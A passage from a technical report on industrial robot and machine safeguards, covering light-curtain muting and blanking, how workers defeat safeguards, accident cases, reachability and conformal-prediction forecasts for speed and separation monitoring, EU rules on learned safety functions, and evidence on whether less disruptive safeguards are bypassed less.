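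Blanking matters most on small, fast machines. A press that stops in 0.1 seconds needs only 200 millimetres for the hand's approach, at the 2 metres per second used in the 2010 edition for short distances. Floating blanking that tolerates two blocked beams raises this to 360 millimetres. If a setter switches it on for one tool and leaves it on for the next, the curtain will probably stay bolted in place, 160 millimetres too close. The machine runs normally, and the usual test with a thick rod may not reveal the change. An inspector needs a test rod that matches the resolution the distance was set for. With fixed blanking, the same mistake is more likely to stop the machine, because the curtain detects that the old bracket is missing.

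### Misuse and accidents

Muting sensors often have trouble detecting mesh containers because their beams pass through the holes. Warehouse News reports that some integrators therefore let the pallet itself trigger the muting, which the rules don't permit. A worker can then put an empty pallet on the conveyor and walk in over it. A standard European pallet is only about 14 centimetres high, while the two light beams in the 2012 article's classic arrangement are 40 and 90 centimetres above the conveyor. An empty pallet would block neither beam, so it can't replace the curtain in keeping people out. DGUV described the same problem with low loads and recommended systems that measure the load's height and mute only that much of the field.

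Narrow loads cause a similar problem without anyone intending it. An opening that gives pallets 1.2 metres wide a clearance of 15 centimetres on each side is 1.5 metres wide. A load 0.8 metres wide leaves a gap of 35 centimetres on each side, or 70 on one side if it runs along the edge, while the curtain is muted. A safe installation can therefore become unsafe when a customer orders smaller pallets.

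An accident in October 2024 at a fish processing company in Lerwick, Scotland, shows how dangerous it is for a machine to mistake a person for goods. According to HSE's *Six-figure fine for fish processing company after supervisor suffered life-threatening injuries*, a supervisor called to clear a blockage in a palletizer found the interlocked gate hard to open and removed a panel instead. As he walked along the stationary conveyor, he triggered a sensor that restarted the machine, and he suffered multiple fractures and two collapsed lungs. HSE doesn't describe it as a muting sensor, but a muting system depends on the same kind of signal. DGUV's article requires proper access doors in addition to pallet openings, and a door that is hard to open gives people a reason to use another way in.

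Two American accidents show how a hand can get past a light curtain. In OSHA's *Employee's hand amputated in press brake*, from 1988, two light cells had failed and left a gap of 3.5 inches (89 millimetres). The operator apparently stepped on the foot switch while her hand was between the dies. The gap came from a fault, but blanking the same beams would have left the same opening, and a resolution of 89 millimetres would call for an allowance of 850 millimetres. In OSHA's *Employee loses part of fingers in press*, from 1991, an operator reached through a clearance zone below a working curtain. The accident happened at 4:30 in the morning, after he had been running the same part for six hours.

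Other reports concern curtains that had been disabled altogether. EHS Today, an American trade magazine, reported an amputation at an Alabama firm whose light curtains had been overridden and out of action for two years. OSHA proposed a $49,000 penalty for this violation. *Florida manufacturer cited for willful violations following fatality* (U.S. Department of Labor) describes the death of a 32-year-old helper in August 2013, after he entered a wire-mesh machine to pick up a fallen bar. In another case, a worker lost part of a finger while clearing a jam in a bag sealer (U.S. Department of Labor, 2016). DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine whose light barrier had been dismantled. The court convicted the managers for tolerating this and imposed a prison sentence and a fine.

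These cases can't show whether muting and blanking are safer than leaving people to disable a curtain that stops production too often. The summaries are short and don't give the number of muted curtains in use, and "overridden" or "disabled" could mean anything from a cut wire to a muting function that never ended. A curtain with a well-designed gap plausibly protects people better than one that has been switched off for two years.

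### Are the newer alternatives harder to fool?

The annex to IEC 62046 contains a simple defence for ordinary muting. The conveyor's control system sends an extra *mute enable* signal when it expects a pallet, and the muting sensors have no effect without it, so covering them between pallets does not mute the light curtain. An enable signal that stays on all day adds no protection, and the annex separately shows what happens if the signal lasts for more than one muting cycle.

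Leuze's *process gating* removes the muting sensors, so workers can no longer use the easiest trick, which is to cover them with a box. The control system sends a signal just before the pallet arrives, and the interruption of the curtain counts as the second signal if it follows within four seconds. According to Warehouse News, the pallet has to be less than 200 millimetres from the curtain when the first signal comes. At 0.2 metres per second, a pallet covers that distance in at most one second, but the curtain accepts any interruption for another three seconds. If the first signal comes when there is no pallet, the curtain lets through the first person who steps into it within four seconds. The first signal comes from the ordinary control program, so a programming error, or a planner that runs the conveyor, could send it at the wrong time.

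A second Leuze system replaces the curtain with two laser scanners that form an upright protective field. Distance sensors measure the load's width and position, and the field opens only where the load is. The space beside a narrow load therefore stays protected, which closes the largest gap in ordinary muting. The system is also harder to abuse, because an object has to pass a measurement, not just interrupt two beams. Someone walking directly behind a tall load, within its outline, could still get in if the field closed late.

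Forklift openings are harder, because the truck doesn't fill the opening and has a driver. Some installations mute the curtain when induction loops in the floor or ultrasonic sensors detect a truck. A person on foot may then follow the truck in, believing that the interrupted curtain has stopped the machine. Warehouse News says the new draft of the standard EN 415-4 no longer permits this kind of muting. Leuze's alternative, *sequential restart*, always stops the machine when a truck enters and restarts it automatically when the loops register the truck leaving in the right order. Twenty 30-second visits per shift would stop the cell for 10 minutes, but the curtain would never be muted. The remaining weak point is the restart, because the loops can detect that the truck has left but not whether a colleague who walked in beside it has left too.

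Warehouse News says that sequential restart reaches PL d and reliably prevents tampering, but the article presents a manufacturer's products and offers no test results. Under IEC 62046, a performance level isn't enough to show that a device suits its purpose, which also depends on how the device senses, where it operates and how it behaves when something fails. SICK adds that standards lag behind the technology, citing the 2013 standard for pallet-wrapping machines as an example. An integrator who uses a newer system may therefore have to justify it with a separate risk assessment, including how a worker could bypass it with an empty pallet or a box, or by changing the settings while unsupervised.

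## Predicting where people will move

The separation formula assumes that anyone near the arm could walk straight toward it at 1.6 metres per second at any moment. Few people do, since a worker at a bench mostly stands still and a passer-by carries on to the next aisle. If software could forecast where a person will be while the arm is stopping, the arm could run faster beside the worker and carry on without slowing for the passer-by.

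### What a correct forecast is worth

A forecast replaces the person's walking distance in the formula with r, the furthest the person could come towards the arm before it has stopped:

d = r + vT + v²/(2a) + C

If the person is certain to stand still, r is zero. The table gives the speed limit, in metres per second, for the arm in the earlier example, which normally moves at 2.0 m/s.

| Distance to person | Worst case (1.6 m/s) | Forecast: comes at most 0.2 m closer | Forecast: stands still |
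|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a worker at a bench 1.0 metre away, the arm could run at twice its worst-case speed even if the forecast left a margin, r, of 0.2 metres. When the worker is more than 2 metres away, forecasting doesn't let the arm run any faster. The forecast only has to cover the arm's stopping time, which is 0.6 seconds at full speed, so the speed gain depends on how small r can safely be over that time.

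### Every position a body could reach

*Reachability analysis* computes every position a person's body could reach within assumed physical limits, without guessing what the person will do. *SaRA* (Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool that does this for the whole body using three models.

The first limits speed. After t seconds, a hand lies somewhere in a ball around its measured position, with radius

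δ + v_max t

where δ is the measurement error (4 millimetres in their tests) and v_max is 2.0 metres per second for every body part they tracked. The second model limits acceleration. It moves the ball along with the hand's measured velocity and gives it the radius

δ + δ_v t + ½ a_max t²

where δ_v is the error in the measured velocity, and a_max is 50 metres per second squared for a hand and 20 for the torso. The third model uses the length of the limbs, since a hand can't be further from the shoulder than a stretched arm allows. The software adds the thickness of each body part. All three sets contain the person, so if any one of them stays clear of the arm until it has stopped, the movement is safe.

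For a person at rest, the acceleration model gives the smaller ball for about the first 0.08 seconds for a hand and 0.2 seconds for the torso. After that, the speed limit gives the smaller one. In the 0.6 seconds the palletizing arm needs to stop, a hand could move 1.2 metres. The separation formula gives only 0.96 metres because it assumes a lower speed. The tool helps most with arms that stop quickly. The test arm took 0.19 seconds to brake on average and 0.53 at most.

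The robot's controller plans each short piece of motion together with a stop that could follow it. If both pass the check, the arm carries out the motion. If either fails, the arm carries out the stop that the controller verified in the previous cycle. The arm therefore always has a verified stop available.

Schepp and colleagues tested this on a six-jointed arm while a motion-capture system tracked the person's upper body, the only part the arm could hit. The person's movements included punches at the arm's tip and a headbutt. The arm stopped before every potential collision, and the tracked points never left the computed sets. The calculation took less than 0.1 milliseconds, far less than one cycle of a robot controller.

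Allowing for every movement a person could make takes up a lot of space. Pereira and Althoff explain in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* that nobody knows how a person will choose to move, so the region the body might occupy grows very fast. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) proposes, as a compromise, computing the reachable set only for actions to which a model of the person assigns a high enough probability. The exact probabilities then matter less, but the set leaves out any action below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 5% and the model gives a sudden step towards the arm a probability of 1%, the set doesn't include that step.

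### Learned forecasts

A learned predictor estimates a person's likely next poses from their recent ones. It is usually a neural network trained on recordings of people moving. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) compares several predictors on Human3.6M, a public collection of motion recordings. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual joint positions, in millimetres.

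| Predictor | 0.08 s ahead | 0.16 s ahead | 0.32 s ahead | 0.4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the last pose doesn't change | 23.8 | 44.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 |
| Best published predictor in the comparison | 9.6 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 57.3 |
| Thumm and colleagues' own | 22.0 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 69.4 |

At 0.08 seconds, the paper's own network hardly beats simply assuming that the person's pose won't change, though the comparison is uneven because the network predicts 13 joints instead of the usual 22. At 0.4 seconds, the best network is 35% better than assuming an unchanged pose. Both errors at 0.4 seconds look tiny compared with the 0.8 metres a hand could travel in that time at 2.0 metres per second.

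But these are averages, which are a poor guide to the rare large errors that injure people. An arm that kept only 6 centimetres from a person's forecast position would hit people regularly.

### From past errors to a margin

*Conformal prediction* sets the margin from the predictor's past errors. Suppose an engineer runs a finished predictor on 99 recorded cases that it wasn't trained on, measures how far the person ended up from the forecast position in each case, and sorts the 99 errors by size. For a target of 95%, the rule is to multiply 0.95 by one more than the number of cases, round up if necessary, and take the error with that rank, counting from the smallest. Here 0.95 × 100 is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.20 metres, the region is a circle of that radius around each new forecast.

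The rule works because the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, provided the case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones. It falls outside the circle only if its error is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. None of this depends on how good the predictor is, so the rule also holds for a bad one, but with a larger circle.

Thumm and colleagues first divide each error by their network's estimated uncertainty. The margin therefore grows when that uncertainty is high, for instance because a pallet hides a person's elbow.

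"Of the same kind" means that the cases are *exchangeable*, so shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of seeing them. If they are, the 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 cases and possible new cases. With different sets of 99, the true coverage would vary by about two percentage points either side of 95%.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the worker who is beside the arm now. Suppose that 90% of cases are ordinary standing and walking, and 10% are sudden reaches, which are the cases in which people get hurt. If the circle contains the person 99% of the time during standing and walking but only 59% of the time during sudden reaches, the overall figure is still 95%, even though the circle misses about four reaches in ten.

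High targets also need a lot of data. A 99.99% region requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, because with fewer, the rank required by the rule is higher than the number of cases.

### What the recent experiments measured

Thumm and colleagues replaced the reachable sets in SARA shield, a control layer built on SaRA, with such regions. Their network takes two seconds of past poses and predicts ten poses covering the next 0.4 seconds, with a separate region for each joint. They trained the network on recordings of five people, calibrated it on half of the recordings of a sixth, and tested it on a seventh. The target coverage was 99.99%.

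| How the region is drawn | Median volume | Joint positions outside it | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 2.0 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 1 in 200,000 | 0.00000016 |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole forecast | 0.413 m³ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000002 |
| Conformal, a threshold per joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 1 in 6,250 | 0.00000095 |
| The network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 1 in 147 | 0.016 |

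The method in the last row allows a dangerous failure about every 60 hours, which is a good argument for calibration. The main result is in the third row, where the regions have 7.6 times less volume than under the speed limit. Distance matters more than volume for a robot, though, and a ball with 7.6 times less volume has about half the radius. The volume ratio would also be lower against a speed limit of 1.6 metres per second, but not below 3.9.

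Coverage fell slightly short of its target of 1 miss in 10,000. One reason may be that the calibration and test data came from different people, who are not strictly exchangeable.

The failure rate of 0.00000095 per hour is just inside the range for PL d, but it depends heavily on where the simulated person stands. Thumm and colleagues calculate that up to 1.3% of forecasts have at least one joint outside its predicted region at some moment, and the software makes 900,000 checks an hour. The rate stays low because they replayed the failed forecasts at random places within 10 metres of the robot, and only 4 of 265 billion placements led to contact. The simulated person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk rises in proportion, a worker who is always in the robot's path would face 26 times the rate, which is in the range for PL a.

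The prediction horizon also limits the gain, because the software enlarges each region at 2.0 metres per second beyond 0.4 seconds. The palletizing arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop from full speed, so r can't be less than 0.4 metres, and the arm would need at least 1.4 metres of distance instead of 1.96.

They also tried the system on a real Franka arm with a depth camera, and the arm stopped before the operator could reach it in every test. They don't report how many people took part, how many stops the forecast avoided, or how an ordinary system would have done.

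Parma and colleagues use a simpler method. They measure the person's acceleration as well as speed and calculate how close the person and the arm would get if the arm began a worst-case stop now. Someone who walks towards a bench at 1.2 metres per second while slowing by 2 metres per second squared will stop after 0.36 metres, whereas at constant speed they would cover 0.72 metres in the 0.6 seconds the arm needs to stop. The forecast is wrong if the person then decides to keep walking.

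Tests in simulation and on a UR10e arm compared two versions of this method with a standard industrial SSM module. The second version strayed 63% less from its planned path than the first. This figure doesn't compare either version with the standard module or measure how many stops the forecast avoided.

The evidence for fewer stops in working factories therefore still comes from Bajrami and colleagues, whose 9% gain was based on past traffic rather than a live forecast.

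### Where the forecast can fail

People move differently depending on what a robot does, but the training and calibration recordings show only how they move around a robot that behaves in a certain way, or around no robot at all. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025), on robots that drive among pedestrians, points out that a new robot plan changes how people move and so breaks a guarantee based on a fixed margin. In the earlier example, if workers learn that the arm no longer stops for them and reach in twice as often, sudden reaches rise from 10% to 20% of cases and coverage falls from 95% to 91%. The software would still report 95% because nothing in it has changed.

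One remedy is to keep updating the margin with new data from the live system, but the guarantee doesn't hold until after a long warm-up. The 2025 work instead simulates how people would respond to each candidate plan and recalculates the regions. Its guarantee carries over to real people only if the simulated people behave like them.

Stumbles are rare, so a small dataset will probably contain none. If one entry in 10,000 involves a stumble, a set of 99 cases has a 1% chance of containing one. Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2.0 metres per second, because the speed-limit model they compared against assumes that people never do. A person who trips or lunges may well move faster than that, so the reported failure rate leaves out some of the most dangerous movements.

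Their software includes a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. The monitor distinguished pictures of tigers from ordinary ones almost perfectly and detected shuffled motion sequences nearly as well, but neither test resembles a person stumbling. After an alarm, the software discards the camera's measurement and assumes that the person is continuing the movement it forecast earlier, which is the wrong assumption for someone who has just tripped.

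This substitution keeps the robot running. It cut the share of time without enough valid camera measurements from 16.6% to 12.6%. Thumm and colleagues call this a 24% reduction in interruptions in real-world operation, though the figures come from the recorded data. The software could still make a fresh forecast only 75% of the time. The rest of the time it relied on older forecasts, which they acknowledge the conformal guarantee doesn't cover.

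The equipment is also an obstacle, because the forecast came from a single chain of camera, desktop computer and graphics card. With no second channel to take over after a fault, it can't meet category 3 on its own, and Thumm and colleagues say that their failure rate is necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The median forecast took 66 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 2.0 metres per second travels 13 centimetres, but a safety function needs a limit on the slowest response.

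### Keeping a worst case underneath

A designer can answer all of these objections by leaving the forecast out of the safety chain. A safety-rated scanner and controller enforce the distance required for a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, and the forecast only advises the planner. A wrong forecast then wastes time but can't bring the arm too close to a person.

Much of the gain from prediction is also lost. With a worker 1.0 metre away, the arm may move at only 0.8 metres per second, however high the forecast probability that the worker will stand still. Slowing early to avoid a stop doesn't require predicting far ahead either, since the arm can drop from 2.0 to 1.4 metres per second in about 0.3 seconds, and an ordinary warning field gives it that much time.

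The remaining use of a forecast is to help the planner choose the robot's next task. If the worker is forecast to spend two minutes at one pallet, the robot can fill another pallet 2 metres away from them at full speed, 2.5 times as fast as it could beside them. A cell with only one pallet gains almost nothing from this.

The layer underneath can also limit the energy of a contact instead of keeping the robot at a distance. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, SARA shield works out whether a possible contact would clamp a body part, and checks that the arm's kinetic energy stays below the pain and injury limits for that kind of contact. In the factory cell in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, the arm's energy in the slow-down zone peaked at 0.295 joules, against a limit of 0.49 for a hand that is free to move.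 An arm with this little energy can work close to people without a forecast of their movements. A large palletizing robot can't, because its contact speed has to stay at a few centimetres per second. Such a robot would gain the most from a forecast, but it would also do the most harm if the forecast were wrong.

### The rules on learned safety functions

A forecast of human movement that replaces the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second becomes part of a safety function. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the new ISO 10218 ties speed and separation monitoring (SSM) more explicitly to functional safety than the old specification did.

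The European Parliament's summary of the EU's new Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. Two of them cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers of some other products may certify themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, according to the draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), but manufacturers of products in these two categories cannot.

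The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a narrow reading could exclude a predictor whose parameters are fixed after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a predictor is covered because its behaviour still comes from learning. Intertek sells such assessments, so it benefits from the broad reading. The Commission has consulted stakeholders, and IBF Solutions expects the results to affect how people interpret the list.

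The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, its detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act.

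EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganize the obligations without removing them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly does jobs that mechanical safeguards used to do.

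The same law narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude software that only optimizes performance, unless its failure would endanger people. A forecast that only helps the planner choose a pallet, with a conventional safety layer beneath it, would probably be excluded, but one that shortens the separation distance would count as a safety component.

International standards offer guidance but not yet requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report and so is not binding, according to the certifier Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have a part with requirements. The part with worked examples was still a committee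 draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Until the successor is finished, a manufacturer who wants a learned forecast inside the safety function has to agree with the assessor, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

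## Whether cheaper protection lowers the rate of bypass

The argument for safeguards that keep production running is that people bypass safeguards mostly to save time. Speed scaling, automatic restart and muting reduce the time lost, so people would have less reason to bypass the safeguards, and fewer would do it.

A direct test would count bypasses in the same robot cells before and after a factory installed such a design. None of the German surveys, the Fraunhofer trial or the laboratory studies of speed scaling did this. Only five of the 202 machines in the 2006 sample were robot systems. The evidence is indirect and comes from other machines and from an American attempt to make drivers wear seat belts.

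### How much of the gain is time

There is good evidence that people defeat safeguards to gain some benefit. In the 2006 sample, Apfeld and colleagues found that 83% of operators even saw a benefit for the company. The evidence that the benefit is mostly saved time is weaker, because many machines offered no safe way to do the job at any speed.

People had defeated a safeguard for automatic running on 100 machines, and 60 of these had no safe solution for when somebody has to reach in. For other modes, such as setting up, the figure was 63 of 82 (77%). Both shares are much higher than the 30 to 40% in the study's overview. The lower figure seems to come from subtracting one total from another, which also counts safe solutions on machines where people had defeated a safeguard for some other job, so the machine-by-machine counts are more reliable.

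In the remaining 59 cases, people could have worked safely but defeated the safeguard anyway. They complained of slower work at 7 of 12 computer-controlled lathes and milling machines and at 3 of 5 presses. At machining centres, they complained of a restricted view in 9 of 15 cases. This complaint puzzled the engineers on the team, since coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece even when the door is open. A faster restart would have helped at the lathes and presses but done little for the machining centres.

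### Saving time may not be enough

Even if operators bypass a safeguard only to save time, giving back most of that time may not change their decision. In the earlier example of a cell with 200 stops a shift, automatic restart cut the lost time from 67 minutes to 13. If bypassing the scanner takes 12 minutes, the German average, an operator recovers that time within the first shift with or without automatic restart. Recovering it would take more than a month of 20 shifts only if all the stops together took less than 36 seconds a shift.

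People don't calculate like this. Redrawing a scanner's field may take longer than moving a switch, and a small annoyance may not seem worth a reprimand. But the rate of bypass needn't fall in proportion to the time saved, and it could stay flat until almost no time is lost.

An observation from the German study points the other way. Workers at an Audi car factory used to defeat the switch on a movable guard with a dummy plug so they could clear scrap from behind the presses without stopping production. According to the plant's safety officer, this is impossible or not worthwhile on today's automated presses because the process runs more reliably. This fits the argument, but he gave no counts, and automation changed the job and the equipment together.

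Apfeld and colleagues also saw more defeats on machines built from 1995 onwards, when the EU Machinery Directive became binding. They suspect that manufacturers unsure of the new rules had "walled in" their machines, and that operators defeated the protection because it got in their way. If so, this would be evidence that more obstructive protection raises the rate of bypass. But we can't tell whether protection was defeated more often on newer machines, or whether those machines were just more common, without knowing how many machines of each age were in use.

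### Doors, fixed guards and light barriers

The best evidence for the argument comes from comparing types of safeguard. In its 2020 to 2022 survey, DGUV asked how often people defeat each type. The last column of the table shows what inspectors found in the older study, which covered 202 machines with 279 defeated safeguards in total.

| Type | "Frequently" | "Permanently" | Together | Defeated examples in the 2006 sample |
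|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 39.1% | 6.3% | 45.4% | 148 |
| Fixed guards, such as fences and covers | 27.7% | 4.4% | 32.1% | 101 |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers, two-hand controls and mats | 13.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% | 15 |

Respondents were three times as likely to report that people regularly defeated doors as to report this of protective devices. We would expect this if people defeat whatever gets in their way, because a light barrier doesn't have to be opened and closed and doesn't block the view.

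But light barriers are also harder to defeat. Apfeld and colleagues give two reasons for the difference: contactless devices don't interrupt the work, and people usually can't fool them with simple means. The survey can't show how much each reason contributes, and only the first supports the argument that less disruptive protection is bypassed less.

Doors also enclose machine tools, where setters need to get close and see, while light barriers often guard openings that people use for loading. The number of each type in use matters too, since a respondent whose firm has two light curtains and eighty doors will know of more defeated doors. The defeated safeguards in the 2006 sample included four light barriers, one light curtain and no laser scanners, but Apfeld and colleagues don't report how many working ones the inspectors saw.

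The category of protective devices also combines different kinds of device. Nine of the 15 devices in the last column are two-hand controls, which burden the operator by occupying both hands in every cycle. The light barriers in these surveys are mostly ordinary ones that stop the machine. The comparison therefore suggests that people bypass light barriers less often than doors, but it doesn't show whether a scanner that slows the robot is bypassed less often than one that stops it.

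### From 37% to 27%

If modern safeguards are less annoying, defeat should have become rarer. The drop between the two German headline figures, from 37% in 2006 to 27.2% later, is not good evidence of this because the first was a share of safeguards in metalworking and the second was a share of machines across all sectors.

The closest match for the older figure is the later survey's result for wood and metal firms, where respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 39.6% of machines. Comparing the two requires knowing how many machines the older 37% of safeguards were spread over. With four safeguards per machine, 37% of machines would be affected if the defeated safeguards were all concentrated on the same machines. If they were scattered at random, 84% would be affected, because the chance that all four are intact is only 0.63⁴, or 16%. The change to 39.6% could therefore be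 a slight rise or a fall of more than half.

DGUV also asked whether people bypass safeguards on more machines today than ten years ago. Most respondents (57.3%) thought fewer, 18.5% thought more, and 24.2% saw no change. This is the better evidence for a fall, but it rests on impressions. Nearly three in ten respondents didn't report more than ten years of experience. Most respondents worked in occupational safety, so they were partly judging their own success. Even if bypassing did fall, that wouldn't show that better safeguards caused it, because standards, training and machines also changed over the same years.

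### What managers tolerate

In DGUV's survey, respondents whose superiors had known of a defeated safeguard estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. They put the share with permanently defeated safeguards at 10.9%, against 5.7%, and 36.8% of them knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, against 17.9% of the others.

DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' "huge influence". Its machine safety expert Stefan Otto goes further in EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), saying that until every workplace has user-friendly safeguards that resist defeat, "superiors are the best protection". The direction of cause is less certain. The question was whether a superior had been aware of a defeat that had already happened, and a superior has more chances to notice in a plant with thirty defeated machines than in one with two. Some of the difference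 would therefore appear even if managers had no influence. Company size also contributes to the difference, because small firms report both more tolerance (59.1% against 45% in large ones) and more defeat.

Still, the figures suggest that better safeguard design may not be enough on its own. If tolerance does cause part of the gap, a factory that installs a better scanner but keeps ignoring taped switches will benefit less than the argument implies. The 22.9% is also evidence against relying on discipline alone, since that share of machines was affected even where no superior was known to have tolerated bypassing.

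### The car that wouldn't start

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from American cars. From August 1973, the US road safety agency NHTSA required new cars to have an *ignition interlock*. The engine started only if the driver was seated and had fastened the front belt or pulled it out more than four inches. Cars of the previous model year had only a buzzer and a light. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies that encourage belt use, describes both systems.

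| Drivers observed | Belted, with buzzer and light | Belted, with interlock |
|---|---|---|
| 138 sites in six urban areas | 28% | 59% |
| 19 US cities | about 28% | about 67% |
| Rental fleet, before the rule took effect | 49 to 51% | 56% |

The figures in the first row come from Robertson (1975), *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Light Reminder Systems*. The abstract confirms that belt use doubled, and adds that 41% of drivers in the interlock cars wore no belt. *Urban Area Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock Belt Systems*, an earlier count in three cities, found that nearly 47% wore none. The cars were almost new, so a large minority of drivers had found a way round the interlock within months.

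According to the Transportation Research Board, belt use in cars with the seat belt interlock fell over time as many owners disconnected or bypassed the device. Congress then prohibited NHTSA from requiring it. *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* (Robertson, 1976) describes the remaining gains in belt use in 1974 to 1976 models as "extremely modest".

The rental fleet results show how much the ability to bypass matters. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and drivers with the more demanding systems were more inclined to. Few people bother to disconnect the system in a rented car, and in the rental fleet the buzzer worked almost as well as the interlock. In privately owned cars of the 1972 model year, a buzzer made no significant difference.

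So far this fits the argument, since people removed the safeguard because it got in their way. But buckling a belt takes a few seconds, so saving time can't have been their main motive. In a 1978 survey, people who rarely wore belts described them as confining and uncomfortable, and many thought the belts were dangerous.

The milder replacement also failed. Cars built after February 1975 needed only a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, which drivers had little reason to disconnect. NHTSA tested the eight-second version in rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of drivers buckled up, compared with 12.8% of those without any reminder. The most effective design in that test kept a light on until the driver sat down and then buckled, so leaving the belt permanently fastened didn't turn it off.

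Drivers do seem to prefer such intermediate designs. *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, in the newspaper The Day, describes a later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which over 80% of participants favoured enhanced reminders and only 32% favoured an ignition interlock. Sixteen participants said they always wore a belt, but a gearshift interlock blocked all of them at first because they were used to buckling up after putting the car in gear. This was the equivalent of a nuisance trip, since they were doing nothing wrong. The participants' opinions don't show whether people would bypass these devices in their own cars after a year.

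Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows the robot whatever the worker does, whereas a seat-belt chime protects drivers only if they respond. SSM is more like the automatic belt, which the car drew across the driver. Most surveys found that these belts raised wearing rates, even though they were cumbersome and easy to disconnect. This is some support for protection that requires no action from the user, as long as it works when people leave it alone.

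### When protection feels mild

People who feel better protected may take less care, which offsets part of the safety gain. This is called *risk compensation*. In a robot cell, workers used to an arm that slows for them might stand closer, step in more often and look up less.

This becomes dangerous mainly when somebody has bypassed the scanner, because the workers' habits stay the same and the arm no longer slows down.

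More frequent entry can offset a lower bypass rate. In a made-up example, workers enter a cell with an ordinary stop 10 times a shift, and somebody has bypassed the scanner in 20% of shifts, which makes an average of 2 unprotected entries a shift. A graded design cuts the bypassed shifts to 5%, but workers now enter 40 times a shift, so the average is still 2. If they entered 60 times, it would be 3, and the cell would be more dangerous even though the bypass rate had fallen by three quarters.

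The evidence for this effect in factories is thin. Apfeld and colleagues report that some machine tools had a mode for watching the process with the door open and little protection, intended for the rare jobs that need it. People often misused the mode, and the researchers concluded that it couldn't be a general solution. This suggests that people extend a convenient form of protection to jobs it wasn't meant for, but the study gives no count. The seat-belt surveys don't help, because roadside observers recorded who was buckled, not how they drove.

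### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial would have to distinguish two explanations that the German comparison does not separate: people may have had less motive to bypass the safeguard, or it may have been harder to defeat. The simplest way is to use the same scanner, controller and password rules in every cell and vary only the settings. Half of the cells would stop when someone crosses a fixed line and wait for a manual reset. The other half would slow gradually as someone approaches and restart automatically, provided that sensors cover the whole floor. Any difference in bypass would come from how much the safeguard interrupts the work.

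Researchers should match cells in pairs by task, robot size and number of jams per shift, then toss a coin to decide which cell in each pair gets the new settings. Both cells should be in the same plant, so that they have the same managers. The drawback is that workers talk, and a bypass trick invented at one cell will soon reach the other.

The trial needs logs, because asking people how often they defeat safeguards would repeat the weakness of the surveys. The safety controller can record changes to its checksum, and a sensor that isn't connected to the safety chain can show whether people were inside while the scanner reported an empty field. For doors, purchases of spare actuators would be a rough check, since switch manufacturers admitted privately to the German researchers that they sell clearly more actuators than switches.

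For each cell, the logs should record new defeats, the hours a safeguard was out of action, and entries during those hours. The entries would reveal risk compensation, which can't be detected from a count of defeats alone.

Logging also changes behaviour, so it has to start in both groups at the same time, ideally three months before the settings change. Managers must respond to defeats in the same way in both groups. Responses can differ widely between companies. Among those interviewed for the German study, Audi's plant imposed no penalties and looked for the cause, while the toolmaker Meissner confiscated the bypass tool and threatened consequences under employment law for a repeat. An ethical trial can't leave a robot running unprotected, so somebody would have to restore each defeated safeguard immediately. This would shorten defeats in both groups, making the number of new defeats the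 most trustworthy measure.

A few weeks would be too short to tell whether the change reduces bypassing. The ignition interlock looked like a success in the first surveys, but more people disconnected it afterwards. A year of follow-up would cover several product changeovers and probably some staff turnover.

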